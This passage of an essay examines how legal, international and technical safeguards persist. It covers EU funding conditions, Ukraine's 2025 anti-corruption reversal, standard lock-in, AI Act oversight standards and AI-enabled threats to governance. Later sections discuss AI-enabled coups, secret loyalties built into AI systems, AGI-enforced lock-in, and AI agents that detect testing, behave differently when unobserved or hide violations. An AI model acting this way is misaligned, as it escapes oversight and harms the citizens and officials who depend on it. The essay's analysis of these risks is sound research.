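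It is hard to say how much the freeze contributed to Orbán's defeat. Hungary's economy had stagnated, and the missing billions gave Magyar something concrete to promise. But voters had other reasons to want a change, and they had re-elected Orbán by a wide margin in April 2022, when the recovery money was already on hold. The freeze clearly affected what the new government did first. Magyar needed the money, faced a deadline, and had the votes in parliament to pass whatever the Commission required.

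Poland found it harder to repair its courts. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023, and within three months the Commission opened access to as much as €137 billion. It relied largely on his plans because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, could veto new laws on the courts. Duda's successor in 2025, Karol Nawrocki, came from the same political camp. The EU had therefore given up much of its leverage before Poland repaired its courts, although withholding the money would have punished a government that wanted to repair them.

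The conditions also cover only the reforms they list. While the Commission was assessing Hungary's progress on judicial independence, Tisza was using a new retirement age to remove Constitutional Court judges. The EU will make its last recovery fund payments at the end of 2026, so it will need other money to withhold if a later Hungarian government reverses the reforms.

### Ukraine's nine-day reversal

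The EU has the most influence over candidates for membership, such as Ukraine. After the revolution of 2014, Ukraine created an anti-corruption bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office, partly to satisfy Western lenders and the EU. In July 2025 its parliament put both under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. This allowed the prosecutor general to take cases away from the two agencies or reassign them.

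| July 2025 | In Ukraine | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Security officers search the homes of bureau staff | G7 ambassadors express serious concern |
| 22 | Parliament passes the law with 263 votes, President Volodymyr Zelensky signs it, and protests begin that evening | The EU's enlargement commissioner calls it a serious step back |
| 23 | Protests grow, and Zelensky promises a new bill | Von der Leyen asks him for an explanation |
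| 24 | Zelensky sends parliament a bill restoring the agencies' independence | He discusses it with European leaders |
| 25 | Protests continue | The Commission says it will hold back about €1.5 billion in aid |
| 31 | Parliament passes the bill by 331 votes to 0, and Zelensky signs it | EU officials welcome the vote |

Foreign pressure alone didn't prevent the law, and parliament passed it the day after the ambassadors' warning. Zelensky changed course only after protests in Kyiv and other cities, the first large ones against his government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The aid cut can't explain his decision, because it came after he had submitted the new bill. The cut also concerned earlier reforms that Ukraine had missed, such as appointing judges to its anti-corruption court.

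But the pressure from the EU and the protests were connected. Ukraine depended on European money to keep its government running during the war, and many protesters feared that the law would end their chance of joining the EU. The prospect of membership gave them a reason to act quickly and Zelensky a reason to listen. Because this is only one case and both pressures came on the same evening, nobody can say how much each contributed.

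In March 2023 Georgia's government withdrew a bill on "foreign agents" after large protests and criticism from the EU. It brought the bill back a year later and passed it despite even larger protests, although Georgia had become an EU candidate in the meantime. In November 2024 it announced that it would not pursue membership talks until 2028. Protests and EU pressure did not stop the law once the ruling party was willing to give up what the EU was offering.

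In November 2025, Ukraine's agencies used their newly restored independence to expose an alleged $100 million kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company involving a former business partner of Zelensky. Two ministers lost their jobs, and the president's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home.

### Does joining the World Trade Organization have a similar effect?

A country that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) promises to follow its trade rules, and often to change laws such as those on customs, subsidies and patents. If it breaks a promise, another member can bring a case and eventually win permission to raise tariffs against it. This gives foreign exporters a reason to watch for violations and local exporters a reason to oppose them.

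Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei studied the economic results of outside commitments in "The Value of Making Commitments Externally" (2009). Some countries had to negotiate for years and promise extensive reforms before they could join the WTO or its predecessor, the GATT. Many former colonies had joined the GATT with few new obligations because the colonial power had already applied its rules there. Comparing the two groups let Tang and Wei partly separate the effect of making commitments from the effect of membership.

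Tang and Wei found that growth and investment rose for about five years after accession, leaving the economy about 20% larger, but only in countries that had gone through the demanding procedure. The commitments helped most where governance was poor, as one would expect if investors had doubted those governments' promises. Countries that accept a long negotiation may also be more determined to reform in the first place. Tang and Wei tried to correct for this, but it is difficult to rule out. Growth and investment are also only indirect evidence that the reforms survived.

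The effect doesn't seem to extend to democracy. *International Organizations and Democratization*, a statistical study of GATT and WTO membership, finds that members are more likely than other countries to be democracies, but mainly because democracies are more likely to seek membership.

Enforcement of trade rules has also weakened. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

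A right to human review would be awkward to protect through trade law, because foreign companies lose little when another country abolishes it and might even prefer to sell fully automated systems there. Some trade agreements already limit how governments can inspect software. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids governments to require access to a company's source code before allowing it to sell its software. Regulators can still ask for the code in a specific investigation, but a government that wanted to inspect every system before it went on sale might have to renegotiate the agreement.

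### What remained of EU data law after Brexit?

Britain copied the EU's data protection regulation into its own law before leaving the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, so the rights, including Article 22's limits on automated decisions, still applied the next day. But they lost their outside enforcement, because the Commission could no longer sue Britain over them and new rulings from the EU's court, such as the 2023 ruling on credit scores, no longer bound British judges. Parliament could also now change the rules with an ordinary Act.

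The first serious attempt to remove Article 22 came within six months, when a government taskforce recommended abolishing it in June 2021. Ministers held a public consultation on the idea, and most people who responded on that point were opposed. In 2022 the government decided to rewrite the article instead of deleting it. Parliament relaxed it in 2025, under a different governing party.

Britain still had a financial reason to stay close to EU law. The Commission can declare that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, which lets companies send data there without extra legal safeguards. It did this for Britain in June 2021, but the decision was due to expire after four years unless the Commission extended it. If a British government had abandoned data protection, British companies would have faced high costs, so they had a reason to object.

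That pressure may have helped to save Article 22 in 2022, though public opposition alone could have been enough. It did not prevent the changes of 2025, and after a six-month extension the Commission still renewed its decision that December, until the end of 2031. The Commission judges a country's data protection as a whole, so a government can weaken one right without losing the decision if the rest of its law stays close enough to the EU's. Companies that depend on the decision care mainly about whether data can keep moving, and they would have little reason to defend a benefit claimant's right to a human decision if losing that right didn't threaten data transfers.

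## Do technical standards outlast laws?

British companies had a reason to stay close to EU data law because leaving it could have interrupted their business. People can have a similar reason to defend technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the width of a railway track, that lets equipment from different makers work together. Anyone who abandons a standard while others keep it loses that compatibility.

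The most common distance between rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width and kept it for his railways. Engineers have usually preferred wider tracks, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economic research, but over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width. Builders matched new lines to the lines they connected to, and replacements for worn-out track and wheels had to fit the equipment still in use.

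### How early adopters decide for later ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained this persistence with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that small, chance events can lock people into one of two competing technologies, even if the other would have served them better.

Suppose government agencies choose, one after another, between two file formats for their decisions. Format A records which official approved each decision, and format B doesn't. Half the agencies prefer A by 10 units of value and half prefer B by 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a format's value, because more software and more trained staff can handle it. An agency that prefers A therefore gets

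10 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A)

from format A, and 0.5 × (earlier adopters of B) from format B. It chooses B once B leads by more than 20 adopters, since the lead is then worth more than the 10 units. From that point every agency chooses B, and the lead only grows.

If the two kinds of agency arrive in random order, each choice is equally likely to raise or lower a format's lead by one. It takes 441 choices on average for one format to get 21 ahead. A format with an early lead of seven has a two in three chance of getting there first.

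The next table shows what it would cost to reverse the result.

| B's lead in adopters | Subsidy needed to win an agency that prefers A | Subsidy needed to win an agency that prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | More than 0.5 | More than 20.5 |
| 100 | More than 40 | More than 60 |
| 1,000 | More than 490 | More than 510 |

In an earlier version of the model, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) pointed out that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has fallen far behind, while large ones may drive out its rival. A government that wanted agencies to record human approval could therefore promote format A cheaply at the start, perhaps by using it in its own ministries. If A became dominant, most agencies would keep using it even after a later government repealed the law that encouraged it.

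The model leaves out several things that could weaken this protection. In the model, agencies choose once and never switch, nobody owns or promotes either format, and the benefit of extra adopters never levels off. Arthur found that if the benefit does level off, the two technologies may share the market.

A safeguard may also be awkward until many people use it. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, one technology is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption. The other starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses the first, although the second would have been better for anyone after the first thirty adopters.

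### What does the keyboard dispute leave standing?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the letters on his typewriter in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the metal arms from jamming. Other machines soon avoided the problem, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. But when touch typing appeared later that decade, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout.

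By the mid-1890s, manufacturers could rearrange a typewriter's keys cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David identified three conditions for lock-in: parts that must work together, costs that fall as more people use the system, and investments that are hard to reverse. He thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

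Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They showed that the experiments behind the largest claims for the rival Dvorak layout were unreliable, and cited studies putting its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert reports a later estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis, describing QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient adaptations to the needs of their time.

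Puffert's verdict seems fair to me. History probably had some influence on which keyboard people use, but the gain from switching wouldn't justify retraining everyone. A safeguard needs only this modest version of lock-in to last. The standard can be slightly worse than its rivals and still survive, as long as switching costs more than it saves.

Liebowitz and Margolis's wider argument also suggests a limit to how long technical standards last. If a change would save a lot of money, someone has a reason to organise it and share the gains. An agency that could save millions a year by dropping human approval would have such a reason, and a single large software supplier might handle the switch for hundreds of agencies.

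Governments can also undo lock-in that private companies can't. British railways used small, old-fashioned coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%, but collieries owned many of the old ones and regulations protected them. A railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had been replaced. After the Second World War the state took over the railways and the mines, and the old wagons were soon replaced.

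### Two internet transitions

Every device on the internet needs an address to send and receive data. IPv4, the system that most networks adopted in the 1980s, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central pool ran out in 2011. Engineers had designed a much larger replacement, IPv6, by 1998. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that IPv6 use among Google's users first passed half on March 28, 2026, at 50.10%. It then fell back to between 45 and 50%, as Jacobs reports in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*.

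The worldwide figure is probably lower. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts it at 42% after adjusting for the number of internet users in each country. India is at 72% and Spain at 10%.

IPv4 lasted because companies had already paid for equipment that used it and found ways for many devices to share an address. It also can't communicate directly with IPv6, so a company that adopted IPv6 still had to support IPv4. APNIC notes that IPv6 was often cheaper for newer networks, such as Reliance Jio's mobile network in India, which had less old equipment.

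Encryption of web traffic spread much faster. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a user and a website, so that no one in between can read or change what they exchange. In 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving websites the certificates they need for HTTPS free of charge. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, says that 39% of page loads were encrypted when the service started, compared with over 95% in many parts of the world ten years later. Willison (2025), using the service's own statistics, gives a lower figure of about 80% for traffic in the Firefox browser.

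A website could adopt HTTPS without waiting for anyone else, because browsers already supported it. Browser makers also began warning people about unencrypted sites. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) says Google planned that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask permission before a user first opened any public site without HTTPS. The remaining sites have been slow to change. By 2020, 95 to 99% of visits in Chrome were encrypted, but the share then levelled off, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*.

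Encrypted messaging spread by default too. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, which helps people organise without a government or company listening. WhatsApp finished turning it on for more than a billion users in April 2016, without their having to do anything. Meta began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. Telegram offers it only in special chats that users must choose to start.

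### Why did Do Not Track fail?

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask companies not to track them across the internet. Firefox added it in 2011, and other major browsers soon did the same. But websites could ignore the request. When Microsoft turned the setting on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's own choice. The group writing the standard closed in January 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

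The setting was widely available, but websites lost nothing by ignoring it and could lose advertising income by honouring it. A default works only if the other side has to respect it, as with encryption, which keeps a message unreadable whether or not an advertiser approves.

A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, works in much the same way, but California requires covered companies to treat it as a request not to sell or share personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics company Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring such requests, among other violations. People could use a similar signal to request a human decision, but agencies could ignore it unless the law required them to honor it.

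### Britain's order to Apple

A government that controls access to a market can defeat a standard that has millions of users. Apple's Advanced Data Protection lets people encrypt their online backups so that Apple can't read them. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. Apple refused to build a way in. Instead, on February 21, it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off.

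Apple's messaging service remained end-to-end encrypted, but Apple may hold a key to messages that people back up without the extra protection. Britain could therefore make messages less private without changing the messaging standard.

The order also covered users outside Britain, and American officials objected that it threatened Americans' privacy. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported a new order covering only British users. Foreign pressure seems to have helped people outside Britain more than those inside it.

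Britain was more cautious about WhatsApp than about Apple's backup protection. The Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the communications regulator to require companies to look for child abuse images in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption, and ministers said the regulator would use the power only when a suitable technology existed. Millions of British voters used WhatsApp every day, whereas most people had probably never turned on Apple's optional backup protection. I suspect this made the government more cautious, though it also had technical doubts.

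### Who writes the standards, and who can change them?

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, lets anyone take part and settles disputes by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. Most industrial standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards organisations. Companies usually supply many of the experts, because they can afford to pay for years of work.

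Lawmakers can copy a standard into law or require people to follow it. EU laws often set only general requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the details. Once the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets those requirements.

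The detailed rules in technical standards are easier to change than the law. Standards organisations can revise a standard without asking any parliament, and the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard or withdraw an existing reference. A committee could therefore weaken what human oversight means in practice without any change to the AI Act. The Court of Justice made such changes harder to hide in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), when it held that the public interest required access to EU-backed standards, which people had often had to buy.

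A joint committee of two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing the AI Act's standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of the end of April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025 the two organisations assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, after the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start.

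In a January 2025 report, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, and about a tenth represented civil society. The group opposes corporate lobbying, and a list of members doesn't show who influenced the text. But the imbalance is plausible, since few claimants' associations can send someone to years of technical meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts, but the national standards organisations vote on them.

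The late standards helped to justify postponing the Act's duties. The Commission first proposed linking the start of those duties to the availability of standards, with a final deadline in case they took too long. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which was safer because an open-ended link would have given companies that disliked the law a reason to let the committee work slowly. The delay to the standards need not have been deliberate, since the requirements were new, the experts disagreed, and the organisations normally take years to agree on a standard.

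### Can anyone standardise human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

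A draft European standard covers human oversight together with record-keeping and transparency. Such a standard can require a stop button, a clear display or a record of every time someone overrules the system. These are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to ensure that the person overseeing the system notices when it is wrong.

Ben Green, in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He warned that oversight could then excuse the use of a bad system and leave a low-level official to take the blame.

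Experiments give some support to this concern. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. A good system would make far fewer false suggestions, but the participants were trained doctors doing their usual kind of work.

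In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights.

Oversight may also become harder as people get used to AI. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using AI in other examinations. Doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28% of these examinations before the change and 22% after. The study wasn't randomized, so a heavier workload or some other change may explain part of the fall.

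"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone in tasks where people had outperformed the AI. Human review may therefore help most where officials know something the system doesn't, such as why a claimant missed an appointment.

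Most of these experiments also test routine supervision, in which the overseer doesn't know which cases are wrong. But in an appeal, the claimant says that something has gone wrong and can provide new information. I expect reviewers to catch more errors on appeal, although these experiments don't test that.

A standard could measure performance instead of listing features. Airport security already does something like this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could plant incorrect recommendations among real ones and count how many its reviewers correct, while making sure that none of the planted errors affect applicants.

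Testing reviewers with planted errors would still take some work. If a reviewer caught five of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 47%, so the agency would need many more tests to judge her fairly. Someone independent would also have to choose the errors, because the agency could plant obvious ones. The method would work best for factual mistakes, such as the wrong income or number of children, because many benefit decisions involve judgement and have no agreed right answer.

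A standard can require organisations to give reviewers enough time, information and authority, and to test whether they catch certain errors, but it can't guarantee sound judgement. A reviewer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one, and a better screen would do little to change that. Limiting the number of cases per reviewer might help more, but it would be more expensive, so companies writing the standard would have less reason to support it.

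### Verification built into chips

Some researchers want to put safeguards into the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. Inspectors could use the snapshots to check whether a company had told the truth about what it trained. Other proposals would let chips report their approximate location, or stop them working unless their licence is renewed.

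Such a feature could gain a very large installed base. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a few decisions could put it in most new data centres. Most chips already in use would lack it, and their owners might take several years to replace them.

But buyers gain little from making their own chips easier to inspect, so the feature probably wouldn't spread in the way Arthur described. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Few people wanted a phone the government could listen to, and the project had failed within about three years. Governments would have to require inspection features, perhaps as a condition of exporting the chips. Even if the features reached most AI chips, a government that opposed inspections could stop sending inspectors without removing any chips.

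## Would these devices hold against actors strengthened by AI?

Inspection features in chips are useless if nobody sends inspectors. The other devices also depend on people, because someone has to refuse to cooperate when a government breaks a rule.

South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority vote. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, he sent troops to the parliament building, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denied this, and the troops never did it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said lawmakers had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

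Machines built to obey the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

### Whose refusal does each device need?

| Device | People whose refusal gives it force | How AI could make their refusal matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional provision | Judges, the officials and soldiers who obey them, protesters | Automated offices and security forces carry out the order anyway |
| Supermajority requirement | Legislators in the minority, and voters who keep them there | Better persuasion and surveillance help one party win the seats it needs |
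| Independent agency | Staff who object, resign or alert journalists | A loyal head runs the agency with AI systems and few staff |
| Statute | Unions, claimants and businesses that would lose from repeal | Employers can replace workers who strike |
| Treaty or other outside commitment | Foreign governments and lenders | A state with a large income from AI has less need of their money |
| Technical standard | Makers and users who would have to pay to switch | AI rewrites the software, so switching costs less |

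Nobody has yet seen most of the effects in the last column. They follow from an argument about what governments need from people, which Kulveit and colleagues make in most detail for the security forces. A government can't treat soldiers and police too badly, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Automated forces would remove that danger. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew, which would have made the resistance to term-limit changes in Burkina Faso or Zambia much harder to organise.

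Governments have ordinary reasons to automate too, such as lower costs and competition with other states. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if a government can control them, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. The lack of conscientious objection benefits only whoever gives the orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a small group seizing power has usually needed many other people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A leader might use AI to build a workforce loyal only to him, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or ministry then bought in good faith. Removal protections and fixed terms would give little defence against a secret loyalty, because the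 lawful officials would still be in their posts.

A slower problem would arise if taxes on AI companies' profits replaced taxes on wages as the state's main source of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, paying people an income from those profits, would give the state influence over them, because they would depend on it for money after losing their own economic influence over it. Someone who relied on a monthly payment might hesitate to join a protest, for example.

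Outside commitments may hold up better than domestic ones, at least for some countries. Magyar's government moved quickly because it needed money that the EU had frozen, and a country with a large AI industry might not have needed it. But most countries will probably buy their chips and AI systems from abroad, and foreign suppliers and their governments could then cut off supplies more important than a grant. That would make outside pressure stronger on countries without an AI industry and weaker on the few that have one, where it would matter most. A foreign government also might not use its influence to protect anyone's right to a human decision, especially if it had automated its own decisions.

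### Could AI make a rule almost permanent?

AI might also make some rules much harder to defeat. People usually evade a rule because nobody notices or because checking every case would cost too much. An AI system could record how long officials spend on each benefit claim and report every decision they approve without opening the file. The legal article *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses "perfect enforcement", in which AI systems detect and punish even the smallest violation. Kolt worries that this would make bad laws harder to resist and reform, since the authorities could punish people before they could challenge a law in court. It would also give great power to whoever controlled the systems. A company, for example, could tell them to ignore its own violations.

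Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. One of their examples is a rule that people must make future decisions democratically. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

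In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a government or alliance that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI could run the country, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. These machines would also stop anyone from building others that didn't.
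3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goal.

The last step addresses a weakness of every human constitution, that later judges reinterpret the text. MacAskill compares this step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

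*AGI and Lock-in* suggests further protection against gradual changes in an AI system's values, such as having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately and follow the majority. If each of eleven systems has a 10% chance of having drifted into the wrong answer, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. But voting can't correct a flaw that all the systems share. Kolt expects shared flaws to be common, because companies will probably build most legal AI agents on a handful of underlying models.

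The same method could enforce a treaty. Two countries would agree to build the treaty into all their military and police machines, and each would check that the other had done so. At present, a government can usually leave a treaty by giving written notice and waiting. Under this arrangement, a new government might give notice and find that its own security forces refused to act on the withdrawal. Checking would require reading a system's goals from its internal numbers, which MacAskill thinks should be possible in principle once the science has advanced.

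The arguments above concern what is feasible, not what is likely, as *AGI and Lock-in* says of most of its own analysis. It also says that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a goal. If that problem stays unsolved, the paper expects AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge, so no human constitution would survive.

A group might not need these tools at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They could then use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

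The leaders' chance of lasting depends heavily on the periods growing longer. If the first period lasted ten years, each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, and the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each, they would have a 48% chance of getting through seven periods, or 1,270 years. If every period lasted ten years, they would have the same 48% chance of getting through only 70 years. No constitution has shown a pattern close to the first. Constitutions do become safer with age, but wars and new technologies still upset them.

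MacAskill thinks a benign version is also possible. The framers of the US Constitution could end up shaping the very distant future if America develops the most advanced AI first and builds their principles into AI-enforced institutions. A safeguard for human influence might therefore have to last only until people could write it into such institutions, though they would then risk locking in its mistakes too.

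### Can AI systems themselves refuse?

If AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, designers could try to make the AI refuse instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert, should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It calls agents without this restriction "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed by them would be far more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

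Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically evaluates the idea in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds a precedent in Spanish law for duties without the rights of a person.

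The proposal relies more on the design of AI agents than on punishment, partly because punishment works badly in government. Legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits, and a lawsuit after a coup would be pointless. An article by the same authors in the online legal publication Lawfare says that governments should use AI agents for high-stakes work only if developers have trained them to refuse to violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

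Law-following AI could replace some of the protection that people now provide by refusing orders. It would be most useful against a plainly illegal order, such as one to drag lawmakers out of parliament. It would do much less against leaders who change the law first, as most of the presidents who escaped their term limits did. A law-following agent would have had little reason to refuse them. Hungary's cardinal laws were also both adopted and removed lawfully.

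The law can also be unclear when someone has to act. Suppose an AI agent had controlled the FTC's offices and computer accounts when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter. Under the precedent then in force, the agent should arguably have refused to lock her out, but the Supreme Court later sided with Trump. Someone would have had to decide in advance whose interpretation of the law the agent followed, and if it followed the president's own lawyers, it would rarely have refused his orders.

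*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats that as one of several open design choices. Developers would also have to choose which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, and how certain the system must be that it is complying. The paper uses "legal alignment" to mean the wider field of designing AI systems to operate within the law. Besides following legal rules, a system might borrow the methods judges use to interpret unclear instructions, or legal ideas about trust and delegation. The paper describes legal alignment as a minimum standard that should complement regulation of developers, not replace it.

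It isn't clear how well the training would work. Kolt mentions projects at his research group in which telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improved its behaviour. But AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently when they think nobody is. A more capable system might also learn to hide its violations. These problems are less serious with human officials, because a court can threaten them with prison. Kolt doubts that threats would deter an AI agent in the same way, because its motives may be very different from ours.

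The requirement itself would also need protection. A legislature could repeal it like any other statute, or exempt the army and police, as the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence. A government with its own copy of a model could retrain it. The requirement would probably be safer if every major supplier built it in and agencies had no convenient alternative, but suppliers can change their minds, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause.

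Kolt raises the deeper problem that AI systems may help write the laws meant to restrain them. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use AI to draft regulations. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to its "constitution", a document that guides how Claude models behave, and says they often supplied first drafts. Kolt also notes that obeying the law is not among the constitution's "hard constraints".

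None of these examples shows an AI system changing a rule for its own benefit. People asked for the drafts and could reject them. Kolt worries that rejecting drafts may become harder as AI systems write, interpret and enforce more of the law. An agent that helped to draft financial regulations might make them more lenient toward transactions by AI agents. The rules might also be so long or change so quickly that legislators couldn't check them without another AI system. An AI agent could then follow the law faithfully without giving people much control over it.

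### Protecting people's ability to govern

In the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that the people who would have to do that checking can lose the ability to do it. Governments spend money on visible crises and neglect slower problems, so they gradually lose the experts who could foresee trouble. Officials also delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. Eventually people still have their votes and formal powers but know too little to challenge what the systems recommend.

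Sahoo's main remedy is to give long-term institutions budgets that the constitution protects and only a supermajority can change. They would then keep their money even if a crisis drew attention away from them. He would also reserve some important decisions for human deliberation even where AI might decide better, so that people keep their skills. He accepts that both measures would waste resources.

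The worry about skills has some support, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, but Sahoo's timetable has much less. He says people would lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures come from his simulation, not from data about real institutions, so they show only what follows from his assumptions.

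Judging by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Hungary's cardinal laws, a protected budget could withstand a hostile government only with an independent head willing to spend it and an electoral system that rarely gave one party a supermajority. Even without these, it might help against ordinary neglect.

### How strong is the case for disempowerment?

The argument assumes that AI will replace people quickly and widely enough to change what governments need from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. They also expect people to remain in control, and more jobs to involve mainly supervising AI.

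If they are right, the history of constitutions, agencies and treaties is a good guide to the coming decades, and legislators have more time to correct their first attempts. But a particular safeguard could fail long before AI had transformed the economy. One ministry can automate its benefit decisions while most companies work as they did before. A ruler who wanted to stop protests wouldn't need robot soldiers if he had surveillance and a fairly small reliable force.

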